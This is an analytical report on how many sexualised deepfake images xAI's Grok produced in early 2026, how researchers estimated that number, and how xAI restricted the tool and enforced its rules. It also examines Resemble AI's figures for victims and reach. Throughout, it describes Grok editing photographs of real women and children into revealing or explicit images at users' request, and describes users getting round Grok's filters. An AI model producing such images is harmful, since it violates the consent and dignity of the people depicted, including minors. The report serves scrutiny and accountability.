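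The number of files is still a poor measure of harm. The stepfather in the Wyoming case made more than 7,000 images of one person, which is terrible for her but is not the same as one image each of 7,000 people. Other fakes reach a large audience with very few files. Ahmed's digest for the week of 28 August led with AI-generated videos of floods in Nepal that drew tens of millions of views. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found in *What's the harm?* (2026) that AI-generated material made up nearly a quarter of everything it checked, and asked how much of that material caused harm.

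Counting files also understates the share of tools whose output stays hidden. Grok's account posted its pictures publicly on X, where Oh could count them. A nudify app normally delivers its pictures only to the customer, so outsiders rarely learn how many there are. YouTube and X sent 5.7 million users to such apps over four months last winter. If each user made one picture, the apps produced more files in that time than Resemble AI counted from every tool in six months.

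## How was the figure of three million sexualised Grok images reached?

CCDH estimated the figure from a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok's account posted publicly on X over 11 days. Its researchers judged 65% of the sample to be sexualised and applied that percentage to all 4.6 million, which gave about three million. CCDH published the estimate on 22 January 2026.

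The 11 days ran from 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026, according to Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine. Some coverage gives 9 January as the last day, but counting that day in full would make 12 days.

### From 20,000 images to three million

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* has CCDH's results:

| | Images in the sample | Share of the sample | Estimated total |
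|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised, adults and children | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 |
| Sexualised, likely children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 |

The first row includes the children in the second. Both estimates imply the same total of about 4.62 million images, so each image in the sample stands for about 231 that Grok posted. Multiplying 12,995 by 231 gives about three million, and multiplying 101 by 231 gives just over 23,000. The last few digits of 3,002,712 come from the multiplication and aren't meaningful.

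Another random sample of 20,000 images would have given a slightly different answer. The usual measure of this variation is the 95% margin of error, which for a share p in a sample of n images is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.65 and n = 20,000, the margin is 0.66 percentage points, or about 30,000 images in the total. Allowing for sampling error alone, the total is between 2.97 and 3.03 million.

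The figure for children is much less precise. The same formula gives a margin of about 0.1 percentage points, which is a fifth of the 0.5% that CCDH found. That makes the range roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images.

Those margins assume that CCDH classified every picture correctly. It used an AI tool for most of the sorting, and MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) also mentions manual review. CCDH reported that the tool had an F1 score of 95%, a measure of accuracy that combines false alarms (innocent pictures marked as sexualised) with misses (sexualised pictures marked as innocent).

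A score of 95% is good, but it doesn't show which kind of error was more common. The true total would be about 2.7 million if all the tool's errors were false alarms, and about 3.3 million if they were all misses. If the two were equally common, they would cancel out. Classification errors could have moved the estimate by up to 10% in either direction, about ten times as much as sampling error could, unless the manual review caught them.

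A person or a program had to judge age from appearance, and a few mistakes could change the estimate for children a great deal. Each adult mistaken for a child added 231 images to it.

### What counted as sexualised

CCDH's broad definition covered photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or situations, images showing sexual fluids, and any image of "a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing", as quoted in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. An ordinary beach picture of someone in swimwear would therefore count. The definition would exclude sexual cartoons because they aren't photorealistic.

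Many of the pictures were more sexual than beach photographs. Engadget lists people in transparent bikinis, people wearing only dental floss or cling film, and Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini with white fluid on her head. But the published results put all 12,995 images in one category, so they don't show how many were explicit and how many showed only swimwear.

CCDH also analysed only the finished pictures, not the prompts or the original photographs, according to The Independent's article on the study, carried by Newswav. It therefore could not separate edited photographs of real people from scenes Grok had invented, or tell whether a photograph was already revealing before Grok changed it. Belanger (2026), in *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*, warned that the figure "may be inflated".

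Four invented cases show how far CCDH's category differs from non-consensual intimate imagery:

| Picture | In CCDH's estimate? | NCII? |
|---|---|---|
| At another user's request, Grok puts a woman from a selfie into a transparent bikini and posts the result on X | Yes | Yes |
| A model asks Grok on X to change the background of her own swimwear photograph | Yes | No |
| Grok invents a woman in underwear from a written description and posts her on X | Yes | No |
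| A man makes a nude picture of a colleague in the Grok app and keeps it | No | Yes |

The last row could be a large group. CCDH sampled only what Grok's account posted on X, but Grok also has its own app and website. Other people can see a picture made there only if the user shares a link, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation under Canada's private-sector privacy law. The commissioner asked xAI how many harmful or non-consensual deepfakes the app and website had produced, and xAI answered that it had no reliable way to tell.

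The European research group AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok and reported in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. The report doesn't explain how the group chose the conversations, so they can't be used to estimate how many sexualised images Grok produced in private. They do suggest that the most explicit material was outside CCDH's sample.

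*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), an earlier AI Forensics study, provides better, though indirect, evidence on consent. It collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were to someone else's post. Common words in requests for images included "her", "put", "remove" and "bikini".

Those percentages cover every kind of request, including factual questions, and only about a quarter or more of the posts asked for an image, so they don't show that 93% of the sexualised images lacked consent. But people mostly used Grok under strangers' posts, and they probably did the same when they asked for images of people in bikinis. A large share of the three million images was therefore probably non-consensual, though no study has measured that share.

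The news agency AFP pointed out in a report carried by CTV News that CCDH had not said how many of the images lacked consent. However, the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents with an AI-written summary, calls all three million non-consensual.

The three million figure is an estimate of images, not victims. Belanger wrote that "perhaps millions were harmed", which would be true only if few people appeared in more than one picture. But Bouchaud describes a single post under which several users asked Grok to sexualise or degrade the teenager in the photograph, and Grok complied each time. Celebrities such as Taylor Swift and Selena Gomez also appear in CCDH's sample, and they may account for many images each. On the other hand, one picture can show several people. CCDH could not have estimated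 the number of victims without identifying the people in the images.

The definition also misses some abuse. AI Forensics gives the example of a picture edited with AI to remove a Muslim woman's hijab, which can humiliate her without showing anything CCDH would have called sexualised.

CCDH's term covers swimwear for children as well as adults, so its figure of 23,000 images of children isn't a count of images that would meet a legal definition of CSAM. In one of its examples, a user had Grok turn a schoolgirl's selfie into a picture of her in a bikini. Whether that is criminal depends on the country, but it is clearly a sexualised use of a real child's photograph. Of the 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, 29 were still publicly accessible in posts on X on 15 January.

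### Other measurements of the same weeks

CCDH campaigns against the harms of social media, and Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending when CCDH published the Grok estimate. CCDH had reasons to want a striking number, so other people's measurements of Grok's output, made in different ways, are a useful check on its estimate.

The closest comparison appeared in The New York Times on the same day. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) started with data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

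They then ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find pictures with women in them and the other to identify sexual pictures. After checking a selection by hand, they estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women.

The two totals are consistent. CCDH's 4.62 million covers two more days, 29 and 30 December, and is about 200,000 higher. That difference is compatible with the 311,762 images that the newspaper found for the nine days ending on 30 December. However, both totals may come from similar commercial data and so share any gaps. Because the number of images jumped at the end of December, they were not spread evenly over the 11 days. The number of sexualised images from 2025 is therefore probably far below the 820,000 that an even spread would give.

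Part of the gap between three million and 1.8 million arises because CCDH included men and children. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women. If the same was true of CCDH's images, about 2.4 million of them showed women, which would account for half of the gap. The remaining 600,000 could come from different definitions, since CCDH counted all swimwear, while the newspaper's second model may not have counted ordinary bikini pictures. Conger and colleagues also described their estimate as conservative.

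Bouchaud's study came out first, on 5 January. Besides the 50,000 posts, it covered 20,000 images Grok made for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January. Google's Gemini model described each image, and 53% showed people in minimal clothing such as underwear or bikinis. A manual check of 100 images gave similar results, but checking so few could miss an error of several percentage points.

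Bouchaud's study is useful mainly as a separate measurement of the share, because it did not estimate how many images Grok had posted in total and most of its dates fall before the surge. It used a different AI model from CCDH's and also found that about half or more of Grok's pictures showed people in very little clothing. When AI Forensics repeated the measurement for 13 and 14 January, the share had fallen below 10%. CCDH's 65% therefore describes a short period, and applying it to Grok's later output on X would give a number that is much too high.

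The results for children agree less well. Bouchaud found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing, or 0.15% of the sample, while CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children, or 0.5% of a sample of the same size. That difference is too large to be due to chance. Users' requests may have changed in January, and CCDH's category was wider, covering sexual poses as well as clothing. Bouchaud also checked by hand only the 2% of images in which Gemini had judged someone to be 18 or younger, and so would have missed any child whom Gemini took for an adult.

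If Bouchaud's rate had held for all 4.62 million images, the total would be about 7,000 instead of 23,000. Even the lower figure means thousands of sexualised images of young people in 11 days, but the uncertainty is larger than CCDH's sampling margin. The 2% figure can also mislead when it appears alone, because it covers every picture of someone who looked 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing.

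Genevieve Oh's hourly count is the hardest to reconcile with the others. CCDH's three million images over 264 hours come to about 11,400 an hour, or 190 a minute. Oh's figure was 6,700. TechSpot, a technology news site, adds that she classified 85% of Grok's images as sexualised, which makes it possible to work out how many images she saw altogether:

| Measurement | Period | All images per hour | Share sexualised | Sexualised images per hour |
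|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | 17,500 | 65% | 11,400 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | 20,400 | at least 41% (women only) | 8,300 |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | 7,900 | 85% | 6,700 |

Oh found the highest share of sexualised images but the lowest number per hour, because she recorded fewer than half as many images in total. Timing may be part of the reason, as her 24 hours came a few days after the peak in a separate count by Peryton Intelligence. Firstpost's *Report reveals Grok AI created 3 million sexualised images* (2026) mentions that count, in which requests to Grok peaked on 2 January, at nearly 200,000 in a day.

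Timing probably isn't the whole explanation, though. If it were, Grok would have posted only about 190,000 images during Oh's 24 hours, compared with an average of about 490,000 a day over those nine days. Oh may have captured only some of the posts. If so, 6,700 an hour is a minimum for that day, and applying that rate to all 11 days gives too low a total. That total, 1.8 million, happens to match the newspaper's estimate, but the two numbers measure different things, so they don't confirm each other.

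Peryton's peak is also lower than CCDH's daily average of about 273,000 sexualised images. Peryton counted requests by searching for particular phrases, which would miss requests worded differently, so its figure is better evidence of when demand peaked than of how much Grok produced.

Canada's privacy commissioner cited news reports for the hourly rate, listed the CCDH and AI Forensics figures beside it, and took no position on the precise volume. In June, the Global News article *Grok AI broke Canada’s laws, created 6K sexual deepfakes per hour* presented the rate as the commissioner's own finding.

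These measurements show that Grok very likely posted millions of sexualised images publicly in those 11 days. About two million is a cautious estimate, and three million is reasonable under CCDH's broader definition. The estimates differ mostly in which revealing pictures count as sexualised.

### What xAI and X have said about the numbers

Neither company has published its own count. Conger and colleagues asked both for comment and got no reply. When AFP emailed xAI about CCDH's study, it received "Legacy Media Lies", an automated response that xAI was sending to journalists whatever they asked.

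Earlier in January, an X spokesperson told reporters that the company removes illegal content, permanently suspends the accounts responsible and works with the police. The spokesperson said people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. The spokesperson was addressing illegal material, which is only part of what the researchers counted, and didn't dispute any estimate.

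Musk came closer to a denial on 14 January, a week before CCDH published, when he said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". Even if true, his statement wouldn't contradict the 23,000 figure, because CCDH's definition of sexualised images also covers children in bikinis.

The companies had to give fuller answers to the Canadian commissioner. X said that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts containing child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images after reports from users in Canada. That is far fewer than three million, but it covers only one country and only posts that users reported and X agreed broke its rules. The commissioner noted that neither company had denied such images were present.

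X also told the commissioner that its countermeasures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. It did not say how many violations there had been before, so nobody can compare that claim with the outside estimates.

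## Why did Grok produce so many of these images, and did xAI stop it?

Grok made so many sexualised images because anyone on X could request one for free by replying to a stranger's photograph, and Grok published the result at once. xAI's restrictions in January 2026 sharply reduced the number on X but did not end the abuse. Journalists were still finding explicit fakes of real women among Grok's public creations in June. xAI gave Canada's privacy commissioner no figures showing how well the restrictions worked in its app and on its website.

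### Requests in public

Grok had been able to edit photographs on X for about eight months before the scandal. Philippe Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, gave the dates in his June findings. Grok's public account on X began making images from written descriptions in March 2025 and editing existing pictures about a month later. In July, xAI added a new image model, Grok Imagine, which was better at keeping a person's face recognisable in an edited picture. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted.

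At the end of the month, the public account's output rose 14-fold from one nine-day period to the next. The button can't have produced most of those pictures directly, because it sent users to Grok's website, where they received the edited picture privately and could choose whether to post it. Dufresne found that the abuse happened mainly through the public account.

More likely, the button drew attention to image editing and the public replies spread the habit. Each picture appeared under the request that had produced it, so anyone who saw one also learned how easy it was to get another. Musk joined in by having Grok put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini, and answered "perfect" (Masnick and Bode, 2026). On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in X's history. He did not mention the images, according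 to The New York Times (2026).

A separate nudify app doesn't spread this way, because it delivers pictures privately, so strangers don't see them and learn to make their own. CCDH's chief executive told the newspaper that nudifying tools had "never had the distribution, ease of use or the integration" that Musk gave Grok. A group of state attorneys general wrote that Grok had made producing and publishing such images "as easy as the click of a button", as Johnson reported for the news site CyberScoop.

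Users can reach Grok's image tools in three places, and xAI restricted them at different times:

| Place | Who sees the result | Start of xAI's block on sexualised images of identifiable people, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's public account, which answers replies on X | Everyone who can see the thread | 8 January 2026 |
| The Grok chat inside X | The user, and anyone the user sends a link | 14 January 2026 |
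| Grok's own app and website | The user, and anyone the user sends a link | 14 January 2026 |

The Consumer Federation of America (2026) wrote that when it called for an investigation of Grok Imagine in August 2025, the app included "friction for using real photos". But on X, a user only had to tag Grok's account under somebody's picture.

X and xAI told Dufresne that they had no process for obtaining consent from the people pictured and didn't need one, because users bear "primary responsibility" for what they generate. In late January, attorneys general were still asking xAI how it would give X users control over whether Grok could edit their content, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Demands Action from xAI* (2026). Dufresne accepted that checking everyone's consent might be impractical on a service like X, and concluded that the companies therefore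 needed strong safeguards to prevent Grok from making the images at all.

xAI had considered the danger and underestimated it. In its privacy assessment, it rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk, given its existing safeguards. It had thought about individuals with bad intentions, and planned to deter them by limiting how much people could do without logging in. According to Dufresne, it had not considered that a large number of users might do the same thing at once.

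xAI also did not assess the public account separately, because it argued that the account was only another way to reach existing services. Dufresne disagreed, because a picture made there goes straight to everyone who can see the thread. X had assessed the previous image model but did not update that assessment to cover Grok Imagine until March 2026.

### The adult setting

Grok Imagine also has a "Spicy" setting, which let users turn AI-generated images into sexualised video clips (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). SpaceX warned investors that this mode and others with fewer safety filters could bring regulatory scrutiny and damage its reputation, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*.

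xAI had a commercial reason to offer it. The technology publication The Information reported in June that two recent xAI employees estimated that "well over half" of Grok's traffic came from pornographic images and videos, adult role-play chats and similar uses. Gruber (2026) quotes the passage. This is an estimate by two people, and it mixes text with pictures and legal material with illegal, so it doesn't show how much abuse there was. It does show why a ban on all sexual content would have cost xAI more than it would cost a company whose customers mostly want help with office work.

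The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* draws on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees. It reports that xAI relaxed its rules on sexual material in a push for relevance and ignored internal warnings about the legal and ethical risks. Safety teams at X had repeatedly told managers that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children.

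The adult setting only partly explains the number of these images on X, because many of them showed real people in bikinis or underwear, which an image generator can draw without an adult mode. The decision to let users change the clothes of someone in a photograph mattered more for those images. The adult setting matters more in Grok's app and on its website, where AI Forensics found that users could make far more explicit images than on X.

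### What xAI restricted, and when

X and xAI told Dufresne that they learned of the problem on 28 December. The main steps after that were these:

- **28 December:** X started its crisis protocol, and both companies began searching for offending posts.
- **3 January:** X's safety account threatened users who made illegal content but announced no change to Grok, as Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) pointed out.
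- **8 January:** xAI limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers. By its own account, it also stopped that account from making sexualised images of identifiable people.
- **14 January:** xAI extended the block to the chat inside X and to its app and website. X announced that Grok's public account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing.
- **15 January:** xAI added restrictions in certain countries, among them the United Kingdom. A class action complains that these did not apply across the United States, according to OpenClassActions' *Class Action Filed Against xAI*.
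- **By June:** xAI had closed the Imagine section of its own service to people who don't pay, and had introduced better detection of minors and of requests to alter clothing.

CCDH's estimate of three million images covers 11 days, from the day after the companies learned of the problem to the day of the first restrictions. X and xAI therefore already knew what Grok was doing when it produced nearly all of those images. Dufresne called the response "insufficient and untimely". He told reporters that the safeguards should have been in place "at the outset, not after the fact", according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*.

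xAI had stayed silent during those days, and a user had asked Grok to write the post that many people took for the company's apology, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026). The post expressed regret for making a sexualised picture of two young girls and called this "a failure in safeguards".

Restricting image generation to paying subscribers shut out most people on X. Social Media Today calculated from SpaceX's filing that about 4.4 million people, fewer than 1% of users, pay for X Premium. But people without a subscription could still generate pictures in Grok's own app, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Common Sense Media, which assesses technology for families, objected that xAI had put the feature "behind a paywall rather than removing it".

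### Did the restrictions hold?

OpenClassActions cites an estimate by unnamed researchers that Grok was still making about 1,500 sexualised images an hour on 9 January, the day after xAI introduced the paywall. That is 78% below the 6,700 an hour that Genevieve Oh had counted a few days earlier. If both counts are roughly right, the paywall made a large difference, though OpenClassActions concludes that it "did nothing to stop the deepfakes".

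Limiting the feature to paying subscribers reduced output less than the number of subscribers would suggest. If subscribers had made these images at the same rate as other users, output should have fallen by about 99%. The heaviest users may already have been paying, and some people probably subscribed to get the feature back, since Grok's replies included instructions for doing so.

The estimate also casts doubt on xAI's dates. If xAI had blocked the public account from sexualising identifiable people on 8 January, Grok should not have been making 1,500 sexualised images an hour the next day, unless most showed invented people. Futurism reported in its running timeline that paying users could still have Grok undress people on 9 January. X did not announce a block until 14 January. Either the first version of the block worked badly or xAI introduced it gradually.

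The effect was clearer by 13 and 14 January, when the share of people in minimal clothing that AI Forensics measured on X had dropped from about half to under 10%. Most of that drop must have come before X's announcement. The number of sexualised images probably fell even more steeply than their share, because the paywall had also reduced the total number of images.

The other tests show that the restrictions had gaps, but not how large they were. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* described a block that stopped the most obvious requests but did not protect men as it did women. In early February, Reuters could still get Grok to produce deepfake nudes, according to Social Media Today.

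WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) appeared in June, days before SpaceX went public. Its reporters looked through public pictures and videos made with Grok Imagine. They found celebrities and at least one politician in degrading scenes, including sex acts, full nudity and women held against their will by a giant man. xAI removed the material WIRED had identified, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

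WIRED's reporters found failures but couldn't tell how often they happen, because they couldn't see the requests Grok had refused or the pictures users had kept private. But the material they found showed well-known women and was public, which should make it the easiest kind for a company to find. xAI left it online until journalists pointed it out, five months after the company's January restrictions.

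In a lawsuit filed on 23 November, Oregon cited tests since January in which Grok could still produce sexualised images in some circumstances, Silverman reported. On 1 December, New Mexico sued over sexualised images of children, according to Willis (2026), in *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*.

Dufresne asked X and xAI for evidence that their safeguards worked and concluded that they had not provided it. He did not run his own tests. He found that the companies had broken Canada's privacy law both by using people's images without valid consent and by using them for a purpose that no reasonable person would consider appropriate. He recommended that they suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that the safeguards were sufficient.

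The companies disagreed with Dufresne's findings and refused to suspend the tool. They agreed to annual independent audits and to quarterly reports with statistics on how well the safeguards work. Dufresne therefore considered the complaint justified and unresolved. He could not fine the companies, and he argued in a news release from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that the law should let him impose fines and issue binding orders.

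### Can better filters solve the problem?

The Riverfront Times wrote that there may be no filter that fixes Grok. It attributed this to an internal xAI analysis cited by The Information and said Canada's privacy commissioner had independently confirmed it. Neither source seems to support the claim.

The internal analysis in The Information's June report found that a significant proportion of requests to Grok's coding model were for pornography or nude images. Herald Business, which summarised the report, wrote that people apparently used the coding model because it was cheaper. Its summary also mentions objections from staff, but no finding about what filters can achieve.

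Dufresne concluded nearly the opposite of what the Riverfront Times reported. He found that robust safeguards, built in before launch, "could likely have prevented" the harmful images while still leaving users an editing tool. He also rejected the idea that the companies could claim it was impossible to limit the harm from something they had made and released.

The technical argument still has some force. An image model learns from many pictures what things look like and how they fit together, so it can draw scenes nobody has photographed. A model that can draw naked adults and has learned what children look like may be able to combine the two, even if its training data included no images of abuse. Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies technology policy at Stanford University, made that point about Grok in PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*, though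 she was speculating about what xAI had used to train it.

Filters leave this ability in place. xAI uses classifiers, programs that sort material into permitted and forbidden, to check each request before Grok draws anything and each picture afterwards. If users made a million forbidden requests a month and the classifiers stopped 99% of them, 10,000 forbidden pictures would still get through. If the classifiers stopped 99.9%, 1,000 would get through. Stricter filters will also refuse more pictures that the company's rules allow, and its customers will complain.

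Allowing adult content makes filtering harder. A filter that blocks all nudity only has to detect nudity, but one that allows nude adults also has to determine whether the person is an adult and whether she is real, and a picture doesn't show whether she agreed. Futurism quoted Fallon McNulty of NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation, calling the problem "much more nuanced" for a model that permits nudity than for one with hard rules. Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* quoted Pfefferkorn warning of "more gray areas" and reported that some xAI workers said they had come across AI-generated CSAM.

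xAI could reduce the ability itself by training a model on less sexual material, but that would also weaken the adult content it offers. It could refuse to edit photographs of people at all, but then nobody could use Grok to fix the lighting in a family portrait.

These difficulties are real, but they don't explain why Grok made so many of these images in January. A rule against changing a real person's clothes into something revealing is fairly simple, and once xAI tried to stop such pictures, their share on X fell by more than four-fifths within two weeks. The argument that some images will inevitably get through applies better to the app and the website, where xAI still wants Grok to make explicit pictures of some people and refuse to make them of others.

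### Half the violations and 10 billion images

The Riverfront Times reported that xAI had cut violations by about half, but that at more than 10 billion images a month this still left an enormous number of harmful pictures. Both figures can be traced to a source, but they shouldn't be combined in one calculation.

The first is the claim X made to Dufresne in March, without giving any totals. xAI provided no comparable figure for its app and website. If X counted the violations it had detected, searching harder would have raised the number, so the true fall could have been larger than half. AI Forensics' results suggest a larger fall, but they measure revealing clothing, whether or not a picture broke X's rules.

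The second number is Grok Imagine's monthly output, which SpaceX's share offering documents put at about 10 billion images and more than 2 billion videos. These totals cover all kinds of content and may include several versions for each request. Nobody outside the company knows what proportion is abusive. The number of violations on X is also unknown, so its halving can't be used to estimate how many there are among the 10 billion images, most of which never appear on X.

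Even at the height of the scandal, Grok's public account was posting images at a rate of roughly 13 million a month, compared with the 10 billion a month in the filing. Output may have grown between January and the filing, but the images that outsiders could count were probably a tiny part of what Grok made. If one in every 1,000 of the 10 billion were a sexualised picture of someone who had not agreed to it, that would be 10 million a month, more than three times CCDH's estimate for the 11 days. The real proportion could be far lower or higher.

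### xAI's defence and its enforcement figures

xAI's position is that the people who ask for illegal pictures are to blame. When it sued the South Carolina user in July, it called Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", as Novak reported. By November the company had become SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, according to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. In its reply to the lawsuits from Oregon and Virginia, it stated that the people who tried to make such material had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It added that it had acted promptly, that its protections are designed to refuse explicit images of minors and real people, and that it works with the police.

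Someone who uses Grok to make sexual images of a child has committed a serious wrong, even if the tool made it easy. xAI's rules prohibited sexualising children and showing real people "in a pornographic manner" before the scandal began. No company can guarantee that its filters will stop every determined person.

But determined rule-breakers can't account for all of these images. Sexualised pictures made up around half or more of everything Grok's account posted in those weeks, which suggests that ordinary users could get them just by asking. Many of the requests may not have broken the rules, because xAI prohibited pornographic images of real people, and a picture of a woman in a bikini isn't necessarily pornographic. X didn't specifically ban revealing clothing until 14 January, after the worst was over.

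xAI gave three figures in its July complaint to show that it acts against offenders: 52,222 suspended accounts, 73,604 reports to NCMEC and 244 arrests. Resemble AI's Ahmed gave the first two in rounded form in his digest of 10 to 16 July, so the figures cover little more than the first half of the year, not "all of 2026" as he wrote in his digest of 3 September.

The figures show that xAI detects some offenders and that some of its information leads to arrests. Masnick and Bode note that several people are facing charges over images made with Grok, in some cases because X reported them. But the law requires American internet companies to report suspected child sexual exploitation (Michigan Public, 2026), so a large number of reports isn't evidence that a company does more than it must. One lawsuit accuses xAI of reporting too little.

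Most of xAI's reports also lacked information that investigators needed. According to Oregon's complaint, which cites data given to Congress, xAI has made more than 135,000 reports since the start of 2025, and fewer than 13,500 were initially actionable. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, calls more than 90% of the reports "completely useless". That goes further than the complaint, where "initially" leaves open that xAI supplied some of the missing details later. If the same proportion held for the 73,604 reports in 2026, investigators could have acted immediately on about 7,400.

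Oregon also cites a jump in the combined reports of X and xAI, from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January, as evidence that Grok's safeguards were weak. That is plausible given the timing, but the companies were also searching much harder in January, so better detection may account for some of the rise. The combined total also includes material unrelated to AI, because X has to report real photographs of abuse as well.

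Ahmed compares the 244 arrests with CCDH's three million images and calls the difference an enforcement gap. The comparison is unfair to xAI, because one person can make thousands of images, police investigations take months, and more than 99% of those three million appeared to show adults. xAI's reports and arrests concern the sexual exploitation of children, so they leave out the adult women whose photographs Grok undressed and can't show that xAI has dealt with most of the problem.

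## What do the figures for victims, reach and money mean?

Resemble AI also drew the report's other headline figures from news coverage, and most of them measure something narrower than their names suggest. The 15,736 victims are only those it could count from published reports. The "potential reach" of 292.8 billion adds up news outlets' audiences, and the $6.95 million in losses covers only reported losses. The $2.24 billion in civil liability is an estimate of what American courts could award, and no court has awarded it.

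### The 15,736 victims

This figure is a minimum because it includes victims only when the coverage described a person or gave a number. Some attacks may add nobody, because the victim in about a third of the incidents in Resemble AI's database is a company, a government body, another institution or the general public.

The average is 19 victims per attack, but a typical attack probably has one victim or none, with a few large cases accounting for most of the total. The count of 15,736 people looks very low for 3.46 million files, at about 220 files per person. Repeated images of the same person explain some of this, as in the Wyoming case, where one woman appeared in more than 7,000.

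Many files also have no identified victim. In his digest, Ahmed described a man's arrest near Houston in August, after the half-year had ended. Police had found thousands of AI-generated sexual images of children. Texas law makes such images a crime whether or not they depict a real child, so prosecutors don't have to identify anyone in them. A case like this can add thousands of files to the count without adding any victims.

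The Grok episode of last winter probably had the same effect on a much larger scale, because CCDH estimated the number of images rather than victims. Its estimate for images of children alone, 23,338, exceeds Resemble AI's total of 15,736 victims, so Resemble AI can't have added one victim for every image. If all three million images showed real people, and each person appeared in 100 of them, there would still be 30,000 people, nearly twice the documented victims of all 821 attacks. Nobody knows the true average, and some of the people in the images weren't real, but most of the real people Grok undressed are probably missing from Resemble AI's count.

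The total isn't a count of people shown in deepfakes either, since it also includes people who lost money to scams.

### A potential reach of 292.8 billion

The reach figure is about 36 times the world's population, so it can't be a number of people. Resemble AI labels the same measure "potential monthly audience" in its database, which suggests that it adds up the monthly audiences of every outlet that covers a deepfake. If three outlets with monthly audiences of 200 million, 150 million and 50 million all covered one fake video, its potential reach would be 400 million. Someone who visits all three would be counted three times, even without opening any of the stories. If the same outlets covered another deepfake a week later, the same audience would add another 400 million to the total.

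Resemble AI described the 296.4 billion for 2025 as "roughly 37 times the global internet population". That would require eight billion internet users, which is nearly everyone alive. About six billion people are online, so the company seems to have divided by the world's population instead.

Reach depends more on the size of the outlets than on their number, so one story on a huge news portal can evidently add more than dozens in ordinary newspapers. In 2025 the highest-impact incidents had 68% of all reach, or about 200 billion. The 54 incidents with five or more sources averaged 1.5 billion each, or 81 billion in total, so at least 120 billion must have come from incidents that four outlets or fewer covered.

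For sexual deepfakes, Resemble AI's reach figure adds up the audience for articles about the abuse. Responsible news outlets don't publish the images themselves, so the figure doesn't show how many people saw them. Non-consensual images and CSAM together accounted for 60 billion of the 2025 total reach, about a fifth. An article debunking a political deepfake adds to that deepfake's reach in the same way.

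The near-match between six months of 2026 and all of 2025 is the comparison that the Riverfront Times mistook for one between volumes of files. It doesn't show that twice as many people saw deepfakes either:

| | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| News stories | 3,253 | 1,760 |
| Stories per month | 271 | 293 |
| Potential reach | 296.4 billion | 292.8 billion |
| Average reach per story | 91 million | 166 million |

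The monthly number of stories rose by only 8%. Nearly all of the increase in reach came from the average audience per story, which grew by more than 80%. Bigger outlets may have started covering the subject, which would fit the worldwide coverage of Grok in January. Resemble AI may also have changed its source of audience data.

### The 22 political cases

Resemble AI found 22 cases of political disinformation with a potential reach of more than a billion each. Tom's Guide wrote "more than 1 billion people", but the measure doesn't count distinct people. At the half-year's average of 166 million per story, a case passes a billion with seven stories, and a fake involving a president can get seven stories in an hour.

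Begeek called these cases "opérations" (operations), which suggests organised campaigns. Tom's Guide's more neutral "incidents" is safer, because Resemble AI's political category can include anything from a foreign influence campaign to a politician's own post. The 22 cases are a small minority of that category. Six weeks after the report, the database listed 227 political incidents for the same six months.

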